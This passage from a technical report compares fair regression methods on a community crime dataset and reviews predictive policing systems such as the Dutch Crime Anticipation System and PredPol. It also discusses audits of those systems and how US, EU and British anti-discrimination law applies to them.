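The test treated ten columns as protected: the four racial shares, four age shares, the foreign-born share and the share of residents with limited English. The models predicted crime from the 72 columns that remained after the deletions described earlier. Petrulionyte and colleagues randomly divided the communities five times, each time using 600 for each optimisation step, 397 to choose settings and 397 for the final test.

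They compared FBO and ITD with four rivals:

- **HSIC**, in its linear form, which fits a linear regression with a penalty on the covariances between predictions and the ten columns.
- **An R² penalty**, which applies Komiyama and colleagues' fraction to a neural network.
- **GDP\***, which estimates the average prediction for each profile by smoothing over similar profiles. Smoothing over all ten columns would have needed 3.6 trillion grid points, so GDP\* compresses them into two combinations that retain 64% of their variance.
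- **Adversarial training**, in which a second network tries to guess the demographic columns from the predictions.

FBO, ITD and HSIC had squared errors at or near the lowest over most of the DPVar range. The R² penalty reached the smallest DPVar, but with much larger errors. GDP\* was competitive when the fairness requirement was loose, and when it was very loose, all the methods had similar errors.

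The published figures compare the new methods only with GDP\*. Each score is the squared error plus a weight times DPVar, with crime rates standardised. The table gives each new method's average score minus GDP\*'s, so a negative number means the new method did better. The brackets show how many of the five runs it did better in.

| Weight on DPVar | FBO minus GDP\* | ITD minus GDP\* |
|---|---|---|
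| 0 | +0.010 (2 of 5) | +0.011 (1 of 5) |
| 0.5 | −0.036 (4 of 5) | −0.023 (4 of 5) |
| 2 | −0.143 (5 of 5) | −0.124 (5 of 5) |
| 10 | −0.025 (4 of 5) | +0.641 (0 of 5) |

FBO's clearest advantage is at a weight of 2, where it reduced squared error by 0.020 and DPVar by 0.062. At a weight of 10, its advantage is small, and the 95% interval (−0.049 to 0.002) includes zero. ITD did much worse than GDP\* at that weight. Its selected penalty was the strongest available in all five runs, so a wider range of penalties might have helped. The five runs also reuse the same communities, and Petrulionyte and colleagues don't claim statistical significance.

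HSIC's result is the most useful for choosing a method for these data. HSIC, a linear regression with a linear penalty, did about as well as two neural networks, and its whole search took 0.6 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for FBO, 47 for ITD and 111 for GDP\*. Nonlinear dependence may therefore matter little in this dataset. However, the comparison puts FBO and ITD at a disadvantage, because they learned to predict crime from 600 communities while the other methods used 1,200.

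The new methods have stronger support elsewhere. In a simulation with a nonlinear disparity that a correlation cannot detect, HSIC and the R² penalty missed it, while FBO came close to the best possible trade-off. On 21 other datasets with artificially chosen sensitive columns, ITD most often had the lowest error at each of three fairness levels. For a crime model, it would make sense to start with the linear penalty, then use a flexible method to check for any remaining nonlinear disparity.

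Four of the ten protected columns describe age, so the test doesn't isolate race. Predicting more crime in towns with many young adults raises DPVar even if the predictions are unrelated to race. The methods may therefore have lost some accuracy by evening out average predictions across age profiles, which few people would demand of a crime forecast.

The small number of communities also makes DPVar hard to estimate. Splitting each of the ten columns into high and low values gives 1,024 possible profiles. The whole dataset has about two communities per profile, and a test set of 397 has fewer than one for every two profiles. The estimate relies on the second network to fill the gaps, and if that network misses a pattern, DPVar will be too low. Petrulionyte and colleagues re-estimated DPVar with a method based on decision trees, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.999 across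 60 evaluations. That makes an error specific to neural networks unlikely, but both methods used the same few hundred test communities, and a different sample could give different values.

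## Debiasing methods that compare two groups of communities

Most debiasing methods for regression compare a protected group of communities with all the others, so their results depend on the cutoff that defines the group. Some change how much weight each community gets before training, some add a fairness requirement during training, and others adjust the predictions afterwards.

### Reweighting communities before training

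An ordinary regression counts every community equally. FairReweighing, the method of Xi and Yu, gives more weight to combinations of race and recorded crime that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated:

weight = density of this race value × density of this crime rate ÷ density of the two together

Density means how common such values are in the data. Suppose 30% of communities are protected, 20% have high crime, and 12% are both. If race and crime were unrelated, 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% would be both, so each protected community with high crime gets a weight of 0.06 ÷ 0.12 = 0.5. Protected communities with low crime make up 18% of the data instead of the expected 24%, so each gets a weight of 1.33. After weighting, 20% of each group has high crime, so knowing a community's group no longer helps predict its crime rate.

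Exact crime rates rarely repeat, so Xi and Yu estimate densities in two ways. One counts the communities within a fixed distance of each value. The other, kernel density estimation, centers a small bell curve on each community's value and adds the curves. Both work with a continuous Black share or with several racial shares at once. An unusual combination, such as a mostly Black town with little recorded crime, can get a large weight, and a few such towns may influence the whole model.

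Xi and Yu prove that their method achieves separation in the training data if the other predictors are independent of race among communities with the same recorded crime rate. Under that assumption, any model that ignored race would also achieve separation, so the proof does not show that the method improves on leaving race out. The assumption also fails badly here. Yeom and colleagues found that a combination of census columns captured at least 85% of the variance in their racial measure, while recorded crime accounted for only 48%.

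The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. In the test where ordinary regression had a mutual information of 0.191, the version that counts neighbours reduced it to 0.022 (0 means separation holds). The variance explained fell from 62.6% to 56.2%.

Protecting the Black, white and Asian shares together reduced accuracy more. The neighbour version cut the measured violation from 0.201 to 0.051 for the Black share and from 0.274 to 0.048 for the white share, and the kernel version cut it to 0.022 for both. The Asian share had almost no violation to begin with. Variance explained fell from 63.5% to 52.9% with the neighbour version and to 49.3% with the kernel version. These are relative losses of 17% and 22%, somewhat more than the 15% that Xi and Yu mention.

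### Penalties on pairs of communities

The older approach of Berk and colleagues compares every community in one group with every community in the other. Each pair gets a similarity score:

similarity = e^−(difference in recorded crime rates)²

With crime rates measured in standard deviations, the score is 1 for two communities with equal rates and 0.37 for two that are one standard deviation apart. Two penalties use it:

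individual penalty = average of [similarity × (difference in predictions)²]

group penalty = (average of [similarity × difference in predictions])²

Training minimises the squared error plus a chosen multiple of either the group or the individual penalty, and a term that discourages large weights. Under the group penalty, a high prediction for one protected community can offset a low prediction for another. The individual penalty prevents this by squaring each difference before adding them.

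The table shows both methods applied to the earlier four-community example, where the recorded rates are 400 and 800 in group A and 400 and 1,200 in group B. Differences are B minus A, and one standard deviation is 615.

| Pair | Similarity | Difference, original model | Difference, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and B1 | 1.00 | 100 | 0 |
| A1 and B2 | 0.18 | 600 | 800 |
| A2 and B1 | 0.66 | −100 | −400 |
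| A2 and B2 | 0.66 | 400 | 400 |
| **Individual penalty** | | 46,900 | 81,900 |
| **Group penalty** | | 10,400 | 1,400 |

Berk and colleagues write that their penalties are "small for any perfect regressor", but here the perfect model has the larger individual penalty. The similarity score falls too slowly to exclude pairs with clearly different crime rates, so the penalty also applies to correct differences between their predictions. Both penalties are zero if every community gets the same prediction, which explains why Steinberg and colleagues saw predictions shrink towards the overall mean when they increased the group penalty.

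To compare datasets, Berk and colleagues defined a price of fairness:

price at α = lowest squared error of any model with at most α times the ordinary model's penalty ÷ ordinary model's squared error

A price of 1.2 at α = 0.5 would mean that halving the penalty raises squared error by 20%. On Communities and Crime, the price rose steadily as α fell, and did so similarly for both penalties. The results appear only in graphs, but a rough ceiling can be calculated. A model that predicts the average rate for every community has no penalty. If the ordinary model explains 63% of the variance, as in Xi and Yu's test, the constant prediction has 1 ÷ 0.37 = 2.7 times the ordinary model's squared error, so the price can't go much above 2.7.

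The loss of accuracy differed a lot between datasets. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, a model could reduce its fairness penalty somewhat with almost no loss of accuracy, but beyond that point the loss rose sharply.

Berk and colleagues also fitted a separate regression to each group. In theory this can only improve the trade-off, but it barely helped on most datasets and sometimes hurt. They suggest that the debate about whether models should use race may matter less than people expect. Communities and Crime is a poor test of that idea, because the smaller group had only 227 communities for up to 128 columns, and a regression on so few rows easily fits chance patterns. The experiment also used 454 random pairs out of about 401,000, and the rule that formed the groups may have compared incomes instead of racial shares.

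### Fairness as a series of yes-or-no questions

Agarwal and colleagues aimed for full distributional parity but allowed a violation of up to ε at any threshold. This is difficult because a continuous scale has infinitely many thresholds.

The solution divides the scale into steps and treats a prediction as a series of yes-or-no answers to whether the rate is at least 0.1, at least 0.2, and so on. Each answer affects the squared error. With steps of 0.1 and a recorded rate of 0.35, a "yes" at 0.3 lowers the error by 0.01, a "yes" at 0.4 raises it by 0.01, and a "yes" at 0.5 raises it by a further 0.03. Ordinary classification software can minimise the total error.

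The algorithm then looks for thresholds where one group gets too many yes answers, increases the penalty for those answers, and refits the model. After many rounds, it returns a random mixture of the fitted models. The approach works with almost any type of model because it enforces fairness only by changing the penalties.

Xi and Yu compared their method with both of these and with a method by Narasimhan and colleagues that concerns how well a model ranks pairs. The last column shows the other separation measure from Steinberg and colleagues, a ratio whose ideal value is 1.

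| Method | Variance explained | Mutual information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 62.6% | 0.191 | 1.579 |
| Berk and colleagues | 55.3% | 0.043 | 1.130 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 54.8% | 0.046 | 1.134 |
| Narasimhan and colleagues | 47.4% | 0.065 | 1.166 |
| FairReweighing, neighbours | 56.2% | 0.022 | 1.099 |
| FairReweighing, kernel | 56.7% | 0.023 | 1.105 |

FairReweighing scores better than the other methods on both fairness and accuracy, although its accuracy is only one or two percentage points higher. It is also simpler because it needs no penalty setting. But Xi and Yu acknowledge that none of the other methods was designed for separation, and the table includes only one setting of each.

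A second comparison, which uses the continuous Black share, is less even-handed. The other methods have the same accuracy as in the first comparison, so they probably still used two groups while FairReweighing used the share itself. FairReweighing reduced the violation to 0.011, compared with 0.048 for Agarwal and colleagues' method, but explained slightly less of the variance (53.2% against 54.8%).

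### Moving both groups to a common distribution

Another option is to leave the model alone and change its predictions. In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020), Chzhen, Denis and colleagues derived the smallest change, in average squared terms, that gives all groups identical distributions. Each community keeps its rank within its group and gets a weighted average of the groups' predictions at that rank:

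new prediction = (A's share of communities) × (A's prediction at this rank) + (B's share) × (B's prediction at this rank)

In the invented example below, 80% of communities are in group A and 20% are in group B. At the 10th percentile, the new prediction is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 500 = 260. The last two columns show a newer method, tail parity, with a threshold of 600.

| Percentile within group | A, ordinary | B, ordinary | Both, full parity | A, tail parity | B, tail parity |
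|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 200 | 500 | 260 | 200 | 500 |
| 30th | 300 | 700 | 380 | 300 | 600 |
| 50th | 400 | 900 | 500 | 400 | 600 |
| 70th | 600 | 1,200 | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| 90th | 1,000 | 1,700 | 1,140 | 1,140 | 1,140 |

Full parity keeps the overall average at 600, but the larger group mostly determines the common distribution. Values for communities in group B fall by between 240 and 560, and those for group A rise by between 60 and 140.

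The mapping also makes the cutoff between groups very important. For example, two towns might each have an ordinary prediction of 600. If the town in group A is at the 70th percentile of its group, its prediction rises to 720. If the town in group B is at about the 20th percentile of its group, its prediction falls to about 320. With a cutoff at a Black share of 3%, the two towns might differ by a few dozen Black residents.

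The analyst must know each community's group to apply this mapping. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) also covers the case where a model can't use race at prediction time. On Communities and Crime, a simple version that used a noisy stand-in for race had a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than an existing method. The study's own algorithm ran up to 28 times faster than that method.

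Tail parity, by Le Nhat and colleagues, equalises only predictions above a threshold, for cases where only a high prediction leads to action. Its two settings are the threshold and the proportion of each group that must stay at or below it, which are 600 and 60% in the table. Communities in the lower 60% of each group keep their predictions, except that any above 600 drop to 600. The top 40% get the same values as under full parity.

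A police department that sent extra patrols wherever the prediction exceeded 600 would then send them to 40% of the communities in each group. The average squared change is 31,200, compared with 43,200 under full parity, but group B's average prediction is still 160 higher than group A's. In the ordinary model, that gap was 500. The method can also set the proportion to the value that minimises the squared change, which is 60% in this example.

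Le Nhat and colleagues tested tail parity on Communities and Crime, using their near-even split by Black share. They held out 20% of communities for testing, used 70% of the rest to fit a random forest (an average of many decision trees), and used the remaining 30% to estimate each group's distribution. They repeated this 20 times. In one illustration, they set the threshold at 0.2, or about 490 violent crimes per 100,000 residents, and the proportion at 40%, values they describe as arbitrary. The two groups' distributions matched closely above the threshold. As the threshold rose, the error moved from its level under full parity towards that of the ordinary model, and the overall gap between the groups widened. They report these results only as graphs.

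The adjustment step had about 480 communities, which the method splits by group and then in half again, leaving roughly 120 for each estimate. By the bound that Le Nhat and colleagues use, the largest error in a distribution estimated from 120 communities is at most 11 percentage points on average. The step doesn't need recorded crime rates, so the 221 communities that lack a violent crime rate could provide useful extra data, though they are concentrated in a few states.

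*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) uses the same two groups and likewise studies partial parity between them. On simulated data, applying constraints at more thresholds brought the groups' distributions closer but increased the error.

### Does fairness always cost accuracy?

Berk and colleagues state that demanding fairness will always reduce accuracy. They are right in one sense, because adding a constraint can't lower the error of a model that already has the lowest error on the training data. But this argument doesn't show how much accuracy is lost, or how the constraint affects errors in new communities.

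In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) minimised disparity subject to a limit on error, the reverse of the usual approach. They adapted Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm to find these models, training on half the communities and testing on the other half. The table gives the gap in average prediction between majority-white and majority non-white communities at each limit on extra training error.

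| Model | Gap, normalised | Gap per 100,000 residents | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest training error | 0.339 | about 820 | 0.0101 |
| Within 1% | 0.299 | about 730 | 0.0103 |
| Within 5% | 0.286 | about 690 | 0.0105 |
| Within 10% | 0.266 | about 650 | 0.0108 |

A tolerance of 1% reduced the gap by 12%, more than half the reduction at a tolerance of 10%. The test error rose by 2% at the tightest tolerance and 7% at the loosest. Each error has a standard error of about 0.0007, so the accuracy loss is hard to distinguish from chance.

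The first reductions add little error because squared error rises very slowly near its minimum. In the earlier two-predictor example, the average prediction rose by 0.63 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the Black share. Cutting that rise by a tenth in the most accurate way adds 0.7% to the squared error, while halving it adds 18% and removing it adds 73%.

Small improvements in fairness can therefore reduce accuracy very little, but Coston and colleagues' results don't show that the same is true of large ones. Even at a tolerance of 10%, nearly four fifths of the gap remained. FairReweighing has a different goal, but its large improvement in separation raised squared error by 15–20%.

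Debiasing can narrow the gap between groups without losing accuracy when the model already in use isn't the most accurate one available. Coston and colleagues also examined COMPAS, a risk score that courts use to assess defendants. They found a model with a gap between Black and white defendants of −0.06, compared with 0.19 for COMPAS, and a slightly lower test error. A police department with an old or poorly fitted crime model might find a similar improvement.

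All of these losses of accuracy are also measured against recorded crime. If the records overstate crime in some communities and understate it in others, part of the apparent loss may not be real. Agarwal and colleagues recommend treating a steep trade-off as a possible sign of poor data. They add that in some contexts it may be best not to use a technological fix.

### What happens to single communities

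Group averages can hide large changes for individual communities. Ruf and Detyniecki, who work for the insurer AXA, compared ordinary models with fair ones produced by Agarwal and colleagues' method, community by community. The table shows some of their results for an ordinary linear regression on normalised crime rates. The disparity, which is the largest gap between distributions at any threshold, was 0.485 for the ordinary model.

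| Tolerance ε | Disparity of fair model | Largest decrease | Largest increase | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.063 | −0.722 | +0.125 | −0.063 |
| 0.02 | 0.115 | −0.797 | +0.142 | −0.059 |
| 0.10 | 0.288 | −0.423 | +0.125 | −0.035 |
| 0.20 | 0.457 | −0.134 | +0.125 | −0.007 |
| 0.23 | 0.480 | −0.024 | +0.125 | −0.000 |

At the strictest tolerance, the fair model lowered one community's prediction by 0.722, or about 1,750 violent crimes per 100,000 residents, which is about three times the average recorded rate. It lowered the average prediction by about 150 per 100,000.

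The increases probably have little to do with fairness. The largest is 0.125 at ten of the twelve tolerances tested, including the loosest, where the constraint has almost no effect. Probably, the ordinary regression predicted a crime rate of −0.125 for one community, and the fair method raised it to zero because it only allows values from 0 to 1. Ruf and Detyniecki also report increases of up to 0.42 when they replaced a random forest with a fair linear model, but those comparisons mix the effect of fairness with the effect of changing the type of model.

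Ruf and Detyniecki propose several corrections, mainly with insurance prices in mind:

- **Capping** resets any prediction that rose to its original value.
- **Shifting** lowers every prediction by the largest increase, so that none rises and the gaps between predictions stay the same.
- **Budget neutrality** adds or subtracts a constant so that the average matches the ordinary model's.
- **Rescaling** squeezes all changes into a chosen range, such as −0.1 to 0.1, and can be combined with a shift.

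The tests of these corrections used data on law students and adults' incomes, not crime. At the strictest tolerance in the table, budget neutrality would add 0.063 to every prediction, which would reduce the largest decrease to 0.659 but raise the largest increase to 0.188. Capping and shifting make sense for prices, since few customers object to a discount, but in a crime model they would push predictions further below the recorded rates. Communities could then lose money if funding for victim services depends on predicted crime.

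Lowering predictions for one group also does nothing for disadvantaged places outside it. Suppose a poor, mostly white town is at the 90th percentile of group A in the earlier example. Full parity raises its prediction from 1,000 to 1,140, although nothing about the town has changed, while the prediction for a prosperous suburb at the 10th percentile of group B falls from 500 to 260. Tail parity also raises the poor town's prediction to 1,140, and it does not change predictions for communities that were already below both the threshold and the cutoff rank. Le Nhat and colleagues warn that badly chosen groups or settings may lead to unintended allocations or "mask deeper structural inequities".

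Pope and Sydnor's method holds the racial share at its average. It avoids this problem because it does not sort communities into groups, but it removes less of the racial gap.

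## Racial and income predictors in real policing, and what the law allows

There is no evidence that any police force uses a model fitted to Communities and Crime. Commanders need to know which streets to patrol this week, but each row of the dataset describes a whole town, and the figures are more than 30 years old. Place-based prediction systems divide a city into small squares and rank them mainly by recent crime. The best-known American system excluded residents' race, but the Dutch police for a time used a figure closely related to race.

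### The Dutch Crime Anticipation System

The data scientist Dick Willems developed the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) for the Amsterdam police. It estimated the risk of crimes such as burglary and street robbery in squares of 125 by 125 metres. According to van Schie's *The Datafication of Race-Ethnicity*, the developers started with squares of 1,000 metres and kept halving them, stopping at 125 because larger squares were impractical for patrols and smaller ones had too low a hit rate.

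Four police teams, in Enschede, Groningen, The Hague and Hoorn, tested CAS in 2015–16. The Dutch police academy (Politieacademie) evaluated the pilot and published the full list of variables. Sixteen came from the national statistics office and described the postcode area around each square. They included average income and the numbers of benefit recipients, single-parent households and "niet-westerse allochtonen". That was the official term for residents with a parent born in Turkey, Africa, Latin America or most of Asia.

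This variable was a count in five categories, not a percentage. CAS also had the total number of inhabitants, so a model could combine the two into a rough share. CAS had no matching count of Western migrants or people of Dutch origin.

The count probably had little effect on the pilot's forecasts. The Politieacademie reported that crime history largely determined the forecasts and that the other variables hardly mattered, partly because the national database supplied only about a third of the variables that CAS used in Amsterdam. The teams couldn't see which variables had produced a forecast.

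DutchNews.nl's *Dutch police to use data mining to predict burglary and muggings* (2017) reported that Willems had told a newspaper that year that CAS left out ethnicity because it was a "politically incorrect variable". The claim that CAS left out ethnicity was probably true of the version then in use, but not of the one the four teams had tested. Van Schie compared the variable lists from 2015 and 2017 and found that the police had dropped the count of non-Western residents without giving an official reason. Van Schie suggests that the count may have been redundant because the remaining columns on income and family composition together served as a proxy for ethnicity.

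Those columns stayed in CAS through 2022, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026), Justice Minister Van Weel's written answers to parliament. The last version used only police records. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* describes a logistic regression whose inputs are recent incidents in or around a square and known suspects living nearby, both over 12 weeks.

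The police phased CAS out from 1 December 2025. The minister said that it no longer met current standards and that fixing it would cost more than it was worth. He also said the police had received no reports of actual discrimination. A member of parliament asked the minister whether he could rule out that CAS had directed more surveillance at neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant origin. He replied only that its results might have led to more intensive surveillance in some neighbourhoods, and he gave no breakdown of predictions or patrols by neighbourhood.

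### PredPol, HunchLab and risk terrain modelling

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, used only the type, place and time of past crimes to predict crime in squares 500 feet (152 metres) wide. Los Angeles, one of its first customers, signed a contract in 2011, but its police dropped the software in 2020, as BuzzFeed News reported. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, known for its gunshot detectors, took over some of its technology and staff.

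SoundThinking already owned HunchLab, which the Philadelphia software firm Azavea had built. HunchLab combined past crimes with features such as bars, schools, transport hubs, weather and the time of year. Descriptions from 2016 also mention census data, which may or may not have included race or income. HunchLab's successor is ResourceRouter. SoundThinking says its forecasts use no personally identifiable information, but that wouldn't rule out using a neighbourhood's racial make-up or average income, since neither identifies anyone.

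Risk terrain modelling, developed at Rutgers University, scores small areas by what is nearby. In a robbery model, risk might be higher near bars, bus stops and vacant buildings. The method focuses on features of places rather than characteristics of residents, although vacant buildings and some types of shop are more common in poor neighbourhoods.

| System | Width of squares | Inputs about residents | Status |
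|---|---|---|---|
| CAS, 2015–16 pilot | 125 m | Non-Western residents, income, benefits, family type, known offenders | Replaced |
| CAS, 2017–2022 | 125 m | Income, age, household type, known suspects | Replaced |
| CAS, final version | 125 m | Known suspects | Phased out from December 2025 |
| PredPol / Geolitica | 152 m | None | Closed at the end of 2023 |
| HunchLab | 152 m in a Philadelphia trial | Census data, details unclear | Succeeded by ResourceRouter |
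| Risk terrain modelling | Often about half a city block | Usually none | A general method, not one product |

Even the Dutch pilot didn't use anything like income by race. Models with separate incomes for white, Black and Hispanic residents seem to be used in research on the Communities and Crime dataset, not in policing.

### Where PredPol sent patrols

The best-known audit of a deployed system is The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). Its reporters analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol made for 38 American jurisdictions between February 2018 and January 2021. They counted the predictions in each census block group, an area of about 600 to 3,000 people, and compared the residents of the most-targeted block groups with those of the jurisdiction as a whole.

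*Minorities Reported*, a summary of the results, says PredPol was more likely to predict crime in areas with many Black and Latino residents in 32 of the 38 jurisdictions (84%), and less likely to target areas with many white residents in 28 (74%). In 27 jurisdictions, The Markup found that the most-targeted areas had a disproportionate share of low-income households. Some white neighbourhoods received no predictions while a nearby community of colour received thousands. In Elgin, Illinois, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had twice as many low-income residents as the city average and more than double the percentage of Latino residents. A deputy police chief there called the result "policing bias-by-proxy".

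PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data incomplete and erroneous, but the company didn't dispute that its software had produced the predictions. PredPol had long argued that its forecasts couldn't be racially biased because they used victim-reported crimes and no demographic data. That description of the inputs is accurate, but it doesn't address the findings about where the software predicted crime.

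A better objection is that The Markup compared predictions with population, which is a test of parity. The journalist Jesse Singal doubted that the findings showed much at all (*Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*). Peterson and Krivo found five times as many recorded homicides and robberies per resident in Black neighbourhoods as in white ones, so even a perfect forecast of those crimes would fail a parity test in most cities. The audit is good evidence about who bore the burden of extra patrols, if officers followed the predictions, but it can't show whether PredPol exaggerated crime in Black and Latino areas.

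Comparing patrols with recorded crime can reverse the apparent racial disparity in policing. In the Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues, eight of the ten neighbourhoods that PredPol most often over-policed were white when the data included all crimes. With a simpler map of recent crime, two of six were white. This comparison, however, assumes that police records reflect crime accurately.

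Block groups are also much larger than PredPol's squares. A square might cover a shopping street at the edge of a block group, where few of its residents go, but the audit would still assign the prediction to all of them.

### Did predictions change arrests?

Extra predictions affect residents only if officers act on them. The Markup obtained records of more than 270,000 arrests from 11 of the police departments. *Minorities Reported* says the reporters found no strong correlation between predictions and arrest rates. But *Predictive Policing Doesn't Reduce Crime, Does Increase Targeting Vulnerable Communities*, from Criminal Legal News, says heavily targeted areas had much higher arrest rates than surrounding areas. Both could be true if PredPol mostly pointed to places where officers already made many arrests, and its daily predictions did little to change what they did there.

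The most direct evidence comes from a field experiment in Los Angeles, which Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler reported in 2018. They randomly assigned days to patrol maps drawn by either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but the random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of neighbourhoods. The experiment's main limitation is that officers used a map of predicted hot spots in both conditions, so it would find no difference if the analyst and the algorithm both sent too many officers to Black or Latino areas.

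Some departments barely used the predictions, and a racial disparity in predictions that officers ignore would not affect patrols. Futurism's *Minority Report* quotes a police captain in Plainfield, New Jersey, who said he didn't believe his force had used them "that often, if at all". Plainfield initially paid $20,500 a year for the predictions, and only 0.1% of those for burglary were correct. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes the wider project behind that figure.

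In the Netherlands, the concern was what officers did once CAS had sent them somewhere. Schalkwijk (2018), in *Inbreng voor rondetafelgesprek AI in het recht*, cited a study by a researcher who accompanied police for 240 hours. People with a visible migration background were the subject of 92% of the proactive stops the researcher saw, although people with a migration background made up 54% of the local population. Schalkwijk says they were stopped almost twice as often as people of Dutch origin, but the percentages imply a rate about ten times as high:

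(92 ÷ 54) ÷ (8 ÷ 46) = 9.8

The ratio is rough because the two groups are defined slightly differently and the people on a street are not always its residents. The study didn't examine CAS patrols specifically, but it suggests that a forecast with no racial bias could still lead to unequal stops if officers choose whom to question.

### Equal protection in the United States

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution requires states and cities to give people equal protection of the laws. If a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny. The classification must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few policies meet that standard. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court used it to reject race-conscious admissions at two universities.

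A patrol model that uses the Black share of a neighbourhood's population as a predictor would probably face strict scrutiny, because it would send officers to places partly on the basis of residents' race. The police could reply that the model classifies places rather than people, and that distinction has some support. In *Parents Involved v. Seattle* (2007), Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote decided the case, wrote that officials could consider neighbourhood demographics when drawing school attendance zones, probably without triggering strict scrutiny. But he was discussing measures that bring pupils of different races together, and a court is unlikely to be as lenient about police patrols that residents experience as a burden.

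Average income for all residents is not a racial classification, so a department could use it with much less legal risk. Income by race is harder to defend. If two towns were identical except that their Black and white residents' incomes were swapped, a model that weighted the two groups' incomes differently would predict different crime rates for them.

Excluding race from a model's predictors makes a constitutional challenge much harder. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a racially unequal effect doesn't violate equal protection unless the government intended to discriminate. To prove intent, a challenger would need evidence beyond The Markup's figures, such as messages showing that officials chose a predictor because it tracked race.

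A forecast about a place is also limited as grounds for stopping a person. The Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000) that presence in a high-crime area is not enough by itself to justify a stop, but that police may consider it alongside other facts, such as flight. A prediction could therefore make it easier to justify stopping someone in a targeted square.

### Title VI and the end of a federal effects test

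Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, which includes many police departments. The statute covers intentional discrimination. For decades, Justice Department regulations also banned methods with an unjustified discriminatory effect, known as disparate impact. After *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals could no longer sue under those regulations, so enforcement depended on the government.

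An audit showing that a neutral model sends more patrols to Black areas could once be grounds for a federal investigation into disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the effects test from its Title VI regulations. Under the department's current rules, such an audit matters mainly as evidence of intent.

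State law can be stricter. Illinois lets residents sue state and local governments over methods that have a racially discriminatory effect. The Elgin figures could matter more under that law than under Title VI, although a court would still have to consider whether the police had a good reason for the method.

### Could a debiasing method be illegal?

A debiasing method that uses race may itself be open to an equal protection claim. The strength of that claim probably depends largely on whether changing a community's racial make-up alone would change its final prediction.

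| Method | Uses race to fit the model | Uses a community's race in its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Racial share held at its average | Yes | No |
| Fairness penalty during training only | Yes | No |
| Other columns residualised on race | Yes | Yes |
| Predictions adjusted separately for two groups | Not necessarily | Yes |

The last two methods are the most open to legal challenge. Full parity, for instance, can give two towns with the same ordinary prediction very different final predictions because of their racial make-up. A town that lost funding for victim services as a result could argue that the government had penalised it for its residents' race.

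The department could answer that it was correcting discrimination in its own records. Courts have accepted race-conscious remedies for specific, well-documented past discrimination, but not for inequality in society generally. The department would need evidence that its records overstated crime in certain areas, and the correction would have to match the error. Mean demographic parity would be hard to justify this way, because it removes the whole difference in average predictions between groups, including any part that reflects real differences in crime.

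Methods that use race only in training are legally safer, though still open to challenge. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld race-neutral admissions rules that a school board had adopted partly to widen access, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The current Justice Department is less tolerant, and its July 2025 guidance warns recipients of federal funds against choosing neutral criteria, including geographic ones, as substitutes for race. These cases and guidance concern schools, jobs and public programmes, so it is still uncertain how a court would treat a debiased crime model.

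Holding the racial share at its average is probably the easiest method to defend, because it gives the same prediction to two places that differ only in racial make-up.

### The European Union's ban covers people, not places

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime. The ban has applied since February 2025. It doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

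The European Commission's guidelines, also from February 2025, say that predictions about places generally fall outside the ban because they don't assess a particular individual. But the ban could apply if the police use the result to score people, for example by giving someone a higher risk score because they live in a high-crime square.

Even the pilot version of CAS would probably have been lawful under this article. It used data about known offenders who lived nearby, but its output was a score for a square. The ban would not stop another force from including ethnicity, the variable that the Dutch police dropped, in a place-based model.

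The Act sets duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems, but these don't yet apply. The Dutch minister told the Tweede Kamer that the high-risk category covers systems meant to predict offences or reoffending. The Act's own list is narrower. It refers to the risk of a natural person offending and to the traits or past criminal behaviour of people or groups, so the duties may not cover a purely place-based forecast either.

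Discrimination law still applies. The minister stated that police may not use systems that cause direct or indirect discrimination, and that processing is unlawful if an algorithm turns out to discriminate. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a case that would test this rule, in which a feedback loop keeps sending more officers to an immigrant neighbourhood with average crime. This can happen even if ethnicity is not an input. The effect would be hard to prove, since residents rarely know how a forecast has influenced patrols.

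### The British duty to check

British law puts more of the burden on the police. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. They must investigate and consider the issue, but the section doesn't require a particular result.

The Court of Appeal applied the public sector equality duty to software in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). The force had tried out live facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court ruled that this breached the duty, even though there was no clear evidence of bias. It did not accept the manufacturer's refusal to disclose details of its training data as an excuse.

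The same reasoning should apply to a crime forecast. A force that bought a system like PredPol would need to examine its likely effects on different racial groups. Saying that the software doesn't use race would be a poor answer, because other variables can act as proxies for it. If the effects were unequal, separate rules on indirect discrimination would require the force to show that using the system was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

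### Keeping racial data for audits

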